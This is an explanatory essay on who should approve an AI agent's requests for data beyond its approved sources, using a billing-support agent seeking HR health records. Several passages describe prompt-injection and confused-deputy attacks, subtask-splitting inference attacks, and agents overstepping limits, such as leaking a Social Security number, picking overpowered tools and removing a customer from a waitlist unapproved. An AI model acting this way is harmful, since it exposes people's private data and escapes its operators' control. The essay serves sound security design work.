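# Who should approve an AI agent's access to data outside its original design

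## How organisations approve access to data, and what an AI agent changes

Access control determines who may read or change which data, and under what conditions. Most organisations designed their access procedures for employees. An employee asks for access, a manager and the person responsible for the data agree, and the IT department opens the account. AI agents now request access too. An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to plan and to act through tools, such as database queries, file searches and email, with limited human supervision. Its operators approve a set of data sources when they deploy it, but partway through a task the agent may request data outside that set. This is called *out-of-design access*, and a person or a rule has to allow or refuse it.

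Existing standards do not specify who should approve access to data. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), requires approval of every request to create an account, but it leaves the approver's title blank for each organisation to fill in.

### The basic terms

Authentication establishes who or what is making a request, usually with a password or cryptographic key. Authorisation determines whether that person or program may do what was requested. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a survey of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) stress this difference because agents make it easy to overlook. Even when a database has verified which agent sent a query, it may have no grounds to assume that the agent's user was entitled to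 make it.

Organisations usually attach permissions to roles such as "billing analyst" and assign people to those roles, rather than granting permissions person by person. This is called role-based access control, and it is simple to run but rather coarse. Surapani and colleagues point out that what a support assistant should see depends on the customer, the state of the ticket and the sensitivity of the record, none of which a role captures. Attribute-based access control instead bases each decision on such facts, so its decisions are only as good as the facts it receives.

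Under the principle of *least privilege*, each user or program gets only the access its task requires. NIST's wording, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, extends the rule to software by including "processes acting on behalf of users". In practice, access is far broader. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one vendor's analysis of cloud systems in which accounts used 1% of the permissions they held, and a study of 447,000 automated workflows on the code-hosting site GitHub in which 99.8% had more access than they needed.

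Much of that excess is *standing access*, permission that lasts until someone removes it. The alternative is *just-in-time access*, which *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) defines as access that begins when a specific task needs it and ends automatically when the task does. In its strictest form, called "zero standing privilege", the agent holds no credentials between tasks.

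The *data owner* is the person accountable for a dataset and for who may use it, usually a business manager. For personnel files, that would be the head of HR. The *data custodian* is the team that stores the data and operates its controls, usually IT. Under SUNY Plattsburgh's *Data Oversight Policy*, owners determine who has access and custodians carry out those decisions. Washington State Department of Corrections' *Data Owner* states that the owner is generally not one of the IT technicians who maintain the system. The distinction matters because IT staff can technically open almost any dataset the organisation holds, and people can easily mistake that ability for the authority to decide who may use it.

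### An employee's request, step by step

Suppose a human analyst in billing support wants to see staff absence records. The US Department of Defense's *System Authorization Access Request (SAAR)* (2022) lays out the usual approval process more plainly than most documents. It is a form on which nearly every stage has its own signature.

The analyst first gives a name, office and job title, and signs to accept responsibility for the account and its use. A short justification follows, and the analyst's supervisor certifies that the job requires the access, giving an expiry date if the need will last less than a year. The information owner and a security officer also sign, and another official confirms the analyst's background check. Technical staff set up the account only after these steps, and record which systems, files and datasets it reaches. The form also has a line for the date when someone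 later revalidates the access.

ELMS's *DD Form 2875 Instructions*, written for users of one system that relies on this form, send it from the user to the supervisor, then the security officer, then the information owner, as "checks and balances". A checklist in STIG Viewer's *Information Assurance* (2026) requires the same approvals on any local form that a department uses instead. An ordinary company usually requires fewer approvals, but the sequence of request, manager's confirmation, owner's approval, provisioning by IT and periodic review is much the same. Approval is divided between the manager, who knows whether the job needs the data, and the owner, who knows what is in the data and whom it could hurt. This is an instance of separation of duties, the rule that no one party may complete a sensitive operation alone.

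Organisations probably skip review more than any other step. NIST expects them to check accounts at an interval they choose, alert account managers when a person leaves, transfers or no longer needs the data, and remove temporary accounts automatically after a set time. It also expects security staff to work out the conditions of access to personal data with the official responsible for privacy. The University of North Texas System's *Information Ownership Guide* (2026) requires owners to keep a list of everyone with access, review it periodically and revoke any access that nobody can still justify. Owners may delegate these tasks in writing, but they remain accountable for them.

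In principle, an agent could go through the same procedure. UNT System defines a "user" as "an individual or automated application". But much of the Defense Department's form concerns the person's citizenship, annual security training and most recent background investigation. The organisation vets a person once, then relies on that judgement for months without closely watching how they use the data. It has much less basis for making such a judgement about an agent.

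### What changes when the requester is an agent

Nobody can list in advance everything an agent will need. Older software accounts were manageable because, as Surapani and colleagues note, a stable program used resources that its designers had fixed in advance. An agent chooses its tools while it works. In a draft paper for NIST, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask the industry how anyone can establish least privilege for an agent whose required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". Parkinson and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant that needs two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one project. Its next task, repairing a failed build, requires permission to change code, and the one after that may involve a different project. One common type of access token would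 cover all these tasks, but it would also give the assistant about 40 tools, 16 of them able to make changes, in every project its user can reach.

It is tempting but risky to give an agent broad access at the start and not review it later. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, illustrates the risk with an invented scenario that requires no exotic technology. A company gives a procurement agent wide access to its finance systems, email and contracts, and checks the permissions only at deployment. An attacker later compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's access and starts changing contracts and approving payments. The audit logs look normal because a trusted agent performed every action.

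An agent can also request access far more often than an employee. The Defense Department estimates that its form takes five minutes, and an employee might file one and then work for a year with the access it grants. In a simulation by Parkinson and colleagues, an agent under an attacker's influence requests another private code repository every minute. The system grants eight of the requests before a limit stops it, then collects a further 22 in a single query to the owner. The numbers are illustrative, but the pace is plausible for software. A three-day approval queue would make such an agent useless, while a stream of instant prompts risks approval fatigue, the decline in attention that comes with approving many similar requests.

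Agents also combine what they read. Surapani and colleagues describe a personal assistant that has permission to use each of four sources (calendar, location, email and contacts) and can infer relationships that no single source disclosed. Employees draw inferences too, but an agent does so routinely and across more material. Approving sources one at a time therefore misses part of the risk. Booth and colleagues ask how an organisation should rate the sensitivity of data once an agent has aggregated it, and whether the user is entitled to see the combined answer. Kurtz and Krawiecka point out that a series of individually authorised actions can also lead to an outcome that nobody approved.

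An AI model cannot reliably distinguish its user's instructions from instructions that a stranger has planted in a document it reads. *Prompt injection* attacks exploit this weakness. Parkinson and colleagues cite a report that a malicious instruction in a public code repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found. Security engineers have an older term, *confused deputy*, for a program with wide permissions that someone without those permissions tricks into acting for them. An approver may therefore receive a request from a known agent, working for a known employee, that originated with an outsider.

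Finally, an agent faces no personal consequences for misusing data. An analyst who signed for access can be disciplined or dismissed for misusing it, and ordinary access control relies heavily on that deterrent. Parkinson and colleagues write, "An agent has no fear of audit", and conclude that limits on an agent need technical enforcement because incentives will not restrain it. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) discussed an incident in which an AI assistant did what a receptionist would have had to explain. It altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list. Its user had not explicitly approved that removal, and the assistant could not undo it.

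### The running example: a billing-support agent

Suppose a subscription company deploys an agent to help its billing-support managers and, at deployment, approves its access to three sources: the billing ledger, the archive of complaint tickets, and a log of changes to prices and invoices. A support manager asks the agent why complaints have risen over the past quarter.

The ledger shows no increase in billing errors, and prices have not changed. In the tickets, many customers complain about slow replies, which cluster in certain weeks and teams. Staff shortages would explain this pattern, so the agent requests the past year's absence records for all support staff, which HR holds.

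The line of inquiry is sensible, and a good human analyst might well have thought of it. The problem is that the file gives each employee's name, dates of absence and reason, and some of the reasons name a medical condition. That detail matters to Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office. Its *How do we handle sickness and injury records?* describes an absence record as one that may give "sickness" or "accident" as the reason but mentions no specific condition. Such a record, without any details of a worker's health, is unlikely to count as special category data, which the law gives extra protection. This company's file does include health details, and UNT System would put health records in the most restricted of its three categories.

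Employees gave HR this information so that HR could administer their sick leave. ICO's *Information about workers' health* accepts that workers should expect to share a proportionate amount of health information for such purposes, and it tells employers to handle the information in ways workers would reasonably expect. Explaining a rise in billing complaints is only distantly related to administering sick leave. The support manager's seniority does not by itself justify access either. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *New ICO guidance for employers processing workers’ health data*, a law firm's summary, says managers should have access only as far as their management duties require. A manager may need to know that four people were away on a Tuesday without needing to know why. A daily headcount for each team might well answer the original question, but the agent did not request one.

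Five parties could plausibly decide. The support manager set the task, and one view is that the agent may see whatever the manager may already see. The IT department runs the permission system and could give the agent access to the file this afternoon. The head of HR is the data owner. The company's risk function could claim the decision because health information is involved. This function consists of the staff who oversee risk, compliance or privacy independently of the business unit that wants the data. Finally, the request could be settled without a person deciding at the time, either by rules written in advance or by a *model reviewer*, an AI model that allows, blocks or escalates another agent's proposed actions.

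The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Read strictly, it would rule out access here. But the company did deploy this agent for a low-risk task, and the sensitive data came up only halfway through. Somebody still has to be in a position to make the decision, even if it is to refuse access.

### Three decisions that are easy to confuse

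Arguments about who should approve an agent's access often confuse three approvals: of the agent's deployment, of a class of data, and of a single request. Parkinson and colleagues separate them in their proposed design. An agent always holds a small *baseline* of permissions. Its owner also sets an *envelope* in advance, which is the most access the agent may obtain without a change of policy. Within the envelope, the agent makes individual requests, and each successful one gives it a temporary grant.

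Approving a deployment settles the agent's purpose and the data it starts with. For the billing-support agent, that data is the ledger, the tickets and the change log. The approval does not cover HR data, although it can appear to. If an engineer gave the agent's account broad reading rights to save time, the agent may already be able to read the absence file, in which case the company has allowed access to health records without anyone considering it. Kurtz and Krawiecka think most organisations currently decide this way, implicitly, through the permissions they grant at deployment. A deployment approval also goes out of date. Surapani and colleagues argue that adding a tool should trigger a fresh approval, since an agent approved to read a calendar poses different risks once it can make payments.

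Approving a class of data means deciding whether agents of this sort may use absence records at all, in what form and for which purposes. The company might let any agent working on a staffing question use daily headcounts, but permanently bar agents from using medical reasons. No task is waiting on the decision, so there is time to think it through. Parkinson and colleagues add a *ceiling*, a list of combinations that no agent may ever hold. The organisation's security function sets the list, and no individual approval can override it. One example is sensitive data together with text from untrusted sources and a channel to the outside world.

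The remaining approval covers a single request to use a particular file, or certain columns of it, for one question until a stated time. Even when the class is permissible, a particular request can be a bad one, because the task does not need the data or because an instruction in a customer's complaint prompted the request. The check also has to happen at the moment of use. In another of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios, a support-ticket agent keeps relying on permissions that its system checked at start-up, and an attacker uses those stale approvals to reach account functions that should have required a new check each time.

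An approval at one level tends to become an approval at another. Surapani and colleagues warn that people who face too many prompts resort to broad "remember my approval" settings, which turn approval of one request into approval of a whole class of requests. Parkinson and colleagues would let repeated requests prompt a review of the baseline, but they treat frequent use only as evidence that the agent needs the data, not that it can safely hold the data all the time. If the head of HR releases the absence file for this quarter's complaints, the agent should not still have it next quarter. The same party need not give all three approvals. IT could be the right body to approve the agent's deployment but not to decide what it may learn about an employee's illness.

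## The view that the user's own access is enough

The simplest answer for a single request is that no new approver is needed, because an agent working for a person should have access to exactly what that person may access. The company has already decided which files a support manager can open, and the manager could open any of them and paste the contents into the conversation. On this view, requiring another approval before the agent reads the same file adds delay without protecting any data.

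The main vendors of workplace assistants design their products around this idea. OpenAI promises in a help page, *Company knowledge in ChatGPT*, that ChatGPT "can only access what each user is already allowed to view". Microsoft promises the same of Copilot, the assistant in its office software. Anthropic applies the rule to connectors, which let its model Claude read a company's drive, wiki or ticket tracker. If an employee cannot open a file in the source system, Claude cannot open it for them.

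These promises only set an upper limit. The view goes further and holds that staying under that limit is enough. Anthropic's own arrangement is somewhat stricter, because an administrator has to make each connector available to the organisation, and then to the employee's group, before the employee can use it. It also suggests that a risk owner approve any connector that can change data. It suggests no such approval for reading, so once a connector is on, the user's permissions largely determine what Claude can read.

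### How delegated access works

*Delegated access* is access that an agent uses on a user's behalf, within the user's own permissions. It usually relies on OAuth, a standard that lets people give an application access to their data without giving it their password.

In the procedure Microsoft describes, opening the agent sends the support manager to an identity service, which signs the manager in and asks for consent to the permissions the agent requests, such as reading billing records. OAuth calls these permissions *scopes*. If the manager consents, the service returns a code, which the agent exchanges for an access token, a string of characters that works like a temporary pass. In Microsoft's sample response, the token expires after 3,269 seconds, a little under an hour.

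Often the agent calls an intermediate service, which needs a separate token to query the database. The intermediate service presents the manager's token and its own credentials to the identity service, and receives an *on-behalf-of token* that is valid only for the database. The database checks this token and then checks whether the manager may read the record. Microsoft attaches roles to the user and never to the intermediate application, so that nobody can use the application to reach data they could not otherwise open.

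*Overlaying Governance* (2026) points out that *scopes* limit what the application may do but do not define what the user may do. Both the agent and the user therefore need permission to read a record. If U is the set of records the user may read and S is the set the scopes cover, the agent can read only U ∩ S, the records in both. The absence file would normally lie outside S because it was not among the sources the company approved at deployment. In practice, the view holds that the user alone can enlarge S, by consenting.

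Even that consent may come too early to mean much. The intermediate service cannot prompt the user midway, so Microsoft lists all the permissions on the consent screen at the start. An administrator can also consent once for the whole company. Either way, the person agreed before anyone had reason to think the agent would request absence records.

### What the view gets right

The company can rely on permissions it already maintains instead of keeping a second set of rules for software. If it moves an employee to another group or closes their account, the agent's access changes too.

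Relying on the user's own access also means that requests don't have to wait for separate approval. Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors* describes a way to connect every eligible employee through the groups that IT already runs, and quotes a customer who says it made AI "something people use instead of request". That is a testimonial on a vendor's page, but avoiding the wait is a real advantage for an agent that needs a dozen files in an afternoon.

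Responsibility stays with a named person, provided that the access token also identifies the agent. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body, distinguishes delegation from impersonation. An agent that impersonates its user acts with the user's credentials, so the logs show its actions as the user's own. A delegated token identifies both the user and the agent, so an auditor can see who gave the authority and which agent used it. The company can still discipline the user who gave the authority, which restores some of the deterrent that an agent by itself lacks.

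South concludes that existing OAuth tools work well when the user is present and all the systems belong to one organisation. The billing-support agent mostly fits that description, so the view deserves serious consideration here.

### Users can open more than they use

Most accounts have unused permissions, which often do little harm when only people use the accounts, because nobody goes looking. A salary spreadsheet can sit unread on a shared drive for years, but an agent that searches every file it can access for relevant material may find it in seconds.

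Petri's *Copilot Didn't Overshare Your Data. Your Permissions Did*, an article in the IT trade press, blames neglected permissions, not the assistant. It advises companies to keep Copilot's search out of obviously risky areas first, then look for less visible oversharing. Microsoft likewise recommends "just enough access". Blaming the permissions is fair, but it concedes that the user's access is a sound limit only where someone has recently checked it, and much of the view's appeal was that nobody would have to do that checking.

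Agents also do not reliably restrain themselves. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 11 agents across 544 scenarios in which six of the agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time.

### Agents with several users, or with none

Delegated access assumes one identifiable user, but employees can now build an agent and share it with colleagues. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* describes two settings for shared agents. Either each person who runs the agent signs in with their own account, or everyone uses a connection that belongs to the agent. In the chat service Slack, the agent generally has to use the shared connection because, as OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) explains, Slack cannot pause a run to authenticate each person.

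If the creator set up that connection with a personal account, colleagues may be able to read data "as the creator". OpenAI recommends using a dedicated service account instead. Builders can restrict what an agent asks an app to do, but the restriction does not filter what the app returns. For example, a rule against searching email for the word "confidential" will not stop a different search from returning a message that contains it.

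South gives the example of a chief financial officer whose agent answers questions in a group channel. The officer is allowed to see salaries and many members of the channel are not, yet the agent answers with the officer's permissions. A safe rule would confine the agent to records that every member is allowed to read, but there is no standard method for enforcing this. In a large channel, those records might also contain almost nothing useful.

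Other agents run when no user is present. According to *AI Identity* (2026), OAuth assumes a person who consents at the time and a single handover from one application to one data system. South gives the example of an agent that spends weeks onboarding a new employee, which is longer than any login session lasts. Such an agent may also pass work to other agents, and *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that an agent can then obtain a token with broader scopes than one held earlier in the chain. Agents that operate a web browser avoid the token system entirely because they click through pages as if they were the user.

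### What permitted sources reveal together

A user may be entitled to each of several sources but not to what they reveal together. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) states the problem formally. An agent is authorised to read each of the sources d₁, d₂ and so on, and combines them into a result r = f(d₁, d₂, …). The access checks on the individual sources do not establish whether the user is entitled to r.

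People who handle classified information call this the mosaic effect, and designers of statistical databases have long faced a version of it. Surapani and colleagues warn that the database defences, such as auditing queries and adding random noise to answers, do not transfer directly to agents that combine many kinds of sources in ordinary language.

An agent can reveal sensitive information by combining data from several sources, even without an attacker. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to agents that use a common tool protocol, gives an example in which a calendar lists an appointment with a Dr. Chen, location data places the user in a medical building, and public records show that Dr. Chen is an oncologist. An agent that innocently mentions the appointment has disclosed a visit to a cancer specialist. Attackers can also exploit this effect. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent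 AI Systems* cites an attack that splits a request into subtasks that are each harmless alone but together break the company's policy. It succeeded 71% of the time across 14 business scenarios. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) examines a setting in which no single agent holds enough information to reveal the secret. One agent has ID numbers and names, another has ID numbers and purchases, and the attacker questions each in turn.

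A defender of the view can rightly answer that the user could have combined the sources by hand, but the effort this took once protected people, and the agent removes it. Suppose the support manager is allowed to see shift rotas and the team calendar. Without opening the absence file, the agent could notice that one employee misses every other Thursday afternoon and suggest a course of medical treatment as the reason. The agent's output also tends to reach people who lacked access to the sources, through a report or a chat channel.

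### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code, from a system directory called SYSX, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in SYSX, so the engineers had given it permission to write to files in that directory, which also held Tymshare's billing records.

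A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler had permission to write in SYSX, so the operating system allowed the write. The compiler overwrote the billing records, and Tymshare lost them.

The code was correct when its author wrote it, but became wrong when the engineers added the permission for SYSX. The compiler then had authority from two sources, the customer and its own licence, and no way to specify which one it was using. The engineers added a command for switching between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two sources of authority. Hardy preferred *capabilities*, references that both identify a file and confer the right to use it. The customer would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, so a customer without one for the billing records could not have the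 compiler write to them.

Delegated access handles this original case well, because an agent that has only the user's permissions has no separate permissions of its own to misuse. Microsoft tells developers that a service acting for a user should never use its own application permissions to call another service.

But prompt injection can make an AI agent a confused deputy even when it has only one authority. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without passing on the read-only limit, and the payment service accepts a valid credential. An outsider may not need to hide the instruction. In an experiment in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an agent gave emails from its owner's mailbox to someone else, including a Social Security number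 and a bank account number. The user's access can justify a request only if the user wanted it, and a valid credential does not establish that.

### Narrower delegation, separate identities and output checks

One fix is to give the agent less than the user's full access. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes a user-signed token that links the user's identity to the agent's and sets conditions such as an expiry time. For chains of agents, *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* would have the system limit the permissions at each step to those held at the previous step, whatever the next agent requests. When a task needs more access than the user granted, South recommends an existing protocol that sends the absent user a request on another device while the agent keeps working.

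These limits work better for files and deadlines than for purposes. Surapani and colleagues observe that a scope such as "files.read" does not encode which task the reading serves or who may receive the result. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed systems that let individual users set an agent's permissions. Three aims recurred: little work for the user, formally defined policies, and enforcement that does not depend on an AI model's judgement. No system fully achieved all three. Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents in mid-2026. In ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser, they could not set any permissions for the browser.

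Another solution is to give the agent its own identity. Microsoft reserves delegated permissions for agents that assist a user and has autonomous agents sign in as themselves. Microsoft argues that this lets a company distinguish an agent's actions from an employee's and keep agents out of its most critical systems. This accommodates agents that act without a user, but it abandons the view that the user's own access is enough. An agent with its own identity inherits no user's permissions, so under Microsoft's scheme the agent, its owner or its sponsor can request further access, and the company must still decide who approves the request.

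Checks on the output address combined data more directly. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) records what each recipient already knows, plans which data each will receive, and looks for sensitive facts the recipient could infer. If it finds any, it makes the data less precise, as a company might by replacing named absences with a team total. However, the agent receives the approved plan only as instructions and can still adapt its actions. *MCP-38* recommends a blunter measure, keeping sources separate unless the user explicitly consents to combining them. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* describes the general problem as unsolved. South more modestly advises matching an agent's permissions to those of the people who will receive its output, which would prevent many bad cases.

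### The billing-support agent, decided twice

Suppose first that the support manager is the user. The HR system refuses the request because the manager may not open the absence file. This is the right result, and nobody had to spend time on it. But if the manager has no access to daily headcounts either, the view offers no way to get even those. The refusal also depends on HR having kept the file closed. If someone once saved a copy to a drive that every manager can open, the agent could read all the medical reasons in it, and on this view that would be acceptable.

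Now suppose the manager asks for help from an HR analyst who administers sick leave and may open the whole file. The analyst puts the same question to the agent and consents to the extra scope, the HR system confirms the analyst's rights, and the agent reads names, dates and diagnoses to explain billing complaints. Every check succeeds, but purpose limitation, the rule that personal data collected for one purpose may not be used for an incompatible one, applies to the analyst as much as to the agent. The findings then go to a manager who could not have opened the file.

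The same token would have worked if the analyst had been correcting someone's sick pay. The manager's lack of access was a good reason to refuse the request, but HR gave the analyst access for a different job, so having that access is not a good enough reason to grant the request.

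## The case for approval by IT and identity teams

If the user's own access cannot settle whether an agent should read a file, the team that would have to grant the agent access could decide. In most companies this is the IT department, or an identity team within it, which creates accounts, issues credentials and removes both when somebody leaves. People who favour this approach see access mainly as a practical matter. An approval has no effect until someone configures a system to allow the access, and a refusal achieves little if the agent can reach the file another way.

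Supporters of approval by IT and identity teams point out that the head of HR knows one group of datasets, while the identity team can see an agent's permissions across the whole company. The team can limit a grant to certain files, to read-only access, or to a single hour. If something goes wrong, the team can disable the agent in minutes, whereas a business manager would have to raise a ticket and wait for IT.

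According to *Back to the Future*, a blog post from NIST, the US standards agency, even an agent with tightly limited permissions may find credentials that someone forgot to delete and use them to reach more data. A data owner who had refused the agent's request might never find out, which is a reason to value the overview that IT and identity teams have.

However, the overview is partly aspirational. NIST also reports that people commonly give agents their passwords, or run them on their own machines under their own accounts, which can make an agent look exactly like the employee to IT.

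### How a zero-trust system handles a request

The technical model behind this view is *zero trust*, a security approach in which a request isn't trusted just because it comes from inside the company's network. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), NIST's guideline, uses an airport to explain the problem. Passengers pass through one checkpoint, and after that everyone in the boarding area is treated as trusted. Zero trust moves the checkpoint as close as possible to each resource, and permission to use one resource doesn't extend to others.

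The checkpoint has two parts. A *policy decision point* decides whether to allow a request, and a *policy enforcement point*, typically a gateway in front of the data, enforces the decision. Rose and colleagues divide the decision point into a policy engine that applies the rules and a policy administrator that opens or closes the connection.

Suppose the billing-support agent requests the absence file in a company that works this way. The gateway in front of the HR system holds the request and forwards it to the policy administrator, which passes it to the engine. The engine checks the agent's identity and permissions, whether its software is approved and up to date, and whether there are reports of a current attack. It also checks the HR system's requirements, such as stronger authentication for sensitive data. Then it allows or denies the request and logs the result. If it denies the request,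 the agent never reaches the database. If it allows the request, the policy administrator creates a credential for that session and configures the gateway to open a connection. The connection closes when the task ends, time runs out or a security alert arrives.

The decision components communicate on a separate network that the agent cannot use. This limits the damage from prompt injection. A malicious instruction in a customer's complaint may cause the agent to send a bad request, but it does not let the agent change the rules.

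An engine may allow a request only if every condition on a list holds, or it may calculate a score. A scoring engine gives each fact a value *x* and a weight *w* chosen by the company, and allows the request if the total, for instance w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, exceeds a threshold set for that resource. Scores respond faster to changing circumstances than fixed rules do. But in a simple sum, a verified identity and well-maintained software can outweigh a doubt about the request itself, so for medical data a company would presumably want some conditions that no score can override.

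Rose and colleagues prefer an engine that also considers past behaviour. In their HR example, the system sends an alert when an employee who normally opens 20 to 30 personnel records a day suddenly requests more than 100. A request for a year of absence records covering a whole department might well trigger the same alert. Normal behaviour is harder to define for an agent whose tasks change daily, so administrators may end up with constant false alarms or a threshold so high that it catches very little.

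These checks don't establish whether explaining billing complaints is a proper use of sick-leave records. The engine can account for that only if someone has written it into the requirements for the HR system. Rose and colleagues give the job of writing those requirements jointly to the people responsible for the data and the people responsible for the business process that uses it. (They call the first group "data custodians", a term many organisations use only for IT.) So even in NIST's model, IT may run the decision point but should not write all of its rules alone.

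### Microsoft's guidance on least privilege for agents

Microsoft's July 2026 guidance applies similar ideas to AI agents, starting from a pattern it considers common. A team gives a new agent a broad "Reader" role because that is quick and the first task only involves reading. Later, the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, so they add write access, again more than the task needs, and nobody reviews the original decision. When an incident occurs, the logs may show which tool the agent used but not who authorised the action.

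Microsoft recommends giving every agent its own identity, a written purpose and a named human owner. Roles should match small tasks, such as summarising labelled documents or drafting a ticket, rather than the organisation chart. Each role should limit where the agent can go, how sensitive the data may be and what the agent may do with it. If a task needs more, the agent receives just-in-time access. Deleting data, exporting it or changing privileges requires an extra approval at the time.

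Every tool should recheck the agent's permissions on each call. Microsoft also wants companies to analyse what an agent's combined roles permit, and to approve the agent again when its workflow changes materially. Moving an agent from billing records to staff absences would seem to be such a change.

This advice is sound, and only an IT team could do much of the work, but it is weaker on who should approve access. Microsoft makes the agent's owner, who probably wants the agent to succeed, responsible for approvals and gives the data's owner no role. Its examples of high-impact actions also fit the absence file poorly. Reading a list of diagnoses doesn't delete anything or change privileges, so the agent might need no extra approval unless someone had already marked the file as sensitive.

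Fast revocation is also less useful here than it seems. Microsoft tells companies to have a shutdown mechanism that "actually invalidates credentials and tokens", and to practise using it. Even after IT has disabled an agent's account, a service that accepts a token without checking whether it has been revoked may go on accepting it until it expires. Revocation also prevents only future access. It works well against an agent that is gradually altering contracts, but an agent can read a year of absence records in seconds, and disabling it five minutes later does not remove the contents from its report or the manager's inbox.

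### NIST's concept paper and the response to it

Booth and colleagues wrote their February 2026 concept paper to prepare for a possible project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products. They limited its scope to agents inside organisations, where IT has the most control, and left agents from untrusted outside sources for later. One of their proposed use cases, an office agent with managed access to several data sources, closely resembles the billing-support agent.

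Booth and colleagues ask how to establish least privilege for an unpredictable agent. This is difficult for IT because an administrator who has to set permissions in advance must either grant too much access or interrupt the work. One of the standards they are considering, Next Generation Access Control, offers some help. It represents users, data and policies in a single graph and can update the policies when a specified event occurs. IT could use it to give an agent access to daily headcounts when a staffing task begins and withdraw that access when the task ends. Someone would still have to decide beforehand that a staffing task justifies seeing headcounts.

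Booth and colleagues also ask how to bind an agent's identity to a human identity, so that a person can authorise what the agent does. Suppose the agent presents a message stating that the head of HR has approved its request. The gateway needs evidence that the approval came from the head of HR, covers this agent and this file, and has not been altered or copied from an earlier request. Booth and colleagues want *non-repudiation* as well, meaning that the approver cannot credibly deny the approval afterwards. These are problems for identity specialists, and HR could not solve them. But solving them would only prove that a person gave approval, and would not settle which person should give it.

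*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a summary of a November conference session, reports that the paper received more than 600 formal responses. *Human Anchored Intent Bound Delegation for AI Agents*, from the think tank FAI, proposes tying every agent to a verified, unique person without disclosing anything about that person. The agent could keep one identity across many jobs, but its authority would last only for the task. In the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*, industry groups similarly want people to be able to authorise specific tasks without giving an agent broad access or their own passwords.

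In its August blog post, which drew on the responses, NIST warns that asking a person to approve every request for data outside an agent's original design risks approval fatigue. It describes several technical measures that would let companies set finer limits. One is AuthZEN, a standard through which the HR system, the billing ledger and the ticket archive could all refer requests to one external decision engine instead of each applying its own rules. Another is Rich Authorization Requests, which in principle would let an agent request two columns of one table, where an ordinary scope might cover every file. NIST also mentions "flight plans", sets of actions that a person approves in advance. These should reduce prompts, but they are little help with data that nobody expected the agent to need.

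NIST has published more since then, but none of it settles who should approve an agent's access. In September, NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting access tokens. Jadhav (2026), in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*, reports that they cover how government agencies and cloud providers should issue, verify and revoke tokens. The IT view relies on these powers. Booth (2026) continued the blog series in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*.

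NCCoE is still deciding on the project's scope, so companies deploying agents now do not have the practice guide it hopes to produce. The project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, offers a summary of the comments and invites more on a rolling basis. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the centre's new term for AI.)

### Knowledge, speed and self-granted access

Administrators know how a database works but often don't know what its contents mean. An identity engineer sees the absence file as a table with a few columns and a sensitivity label that may be years old. The label may not show whether the column of reasons for absence names medical conditions. The engineer could open the file to check, but that would mean reading colleagues' diagnoses just to process a request. HR staff already know what is in the column and what the company told employees when it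 collected the information.

IT may also have incentives to approve requests. Service desks often have targets for closing requests quickly, and people complain when they have to wait. A bad approval harms the employees whose illnesses a manager can now read about, and they may never learn of it.

Microsoft warns that teams grant administrator roles to get a pilot project started and then never reduce them. Rose and colleagues expect a new zero-trust system to refuse some legitimate requests at first, so that administrators have to adjust the rules until the business can function. People report wrong refusals much more readily than wrong approvals, so those adjustments will probably make the rules more lenient. This account of IT teams is plausible, but neither source measures how often they loosen access under pressure.

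Administrators can also grant access to themselves. Rose and colleagues warn that anyone who can configure the policy engine may be able to make unapproved changes, and they say the system must log every change for audit. The log is a much better safeguard if somebody outside the team reads it and the team cannot edit it. Administrators' power to grant access also makes their accounts valuable to attackers.

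Attackers could also exploit AI agents used for IT administration. Rose and colleagues warned in 2020 that such an agent could become a "confused deputy", tricked into using its own privileges to widen an attacker's access. They noted that a software agent may need only a simple key to log in where a human administrator would need to pass a second check.

### If IT only enforces what others decide

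Defenders of IT's role reasonably reply that IT can enforce and record other people's decisions about what data is for, rather than make those decisions itself, as custodians do under SUNY Plattsburgh's policy. For example, if HR decides that managers may see daily headcounts, IT writes the rule, issues a temporary credential, and logs who made the decision and which agent used the credential.

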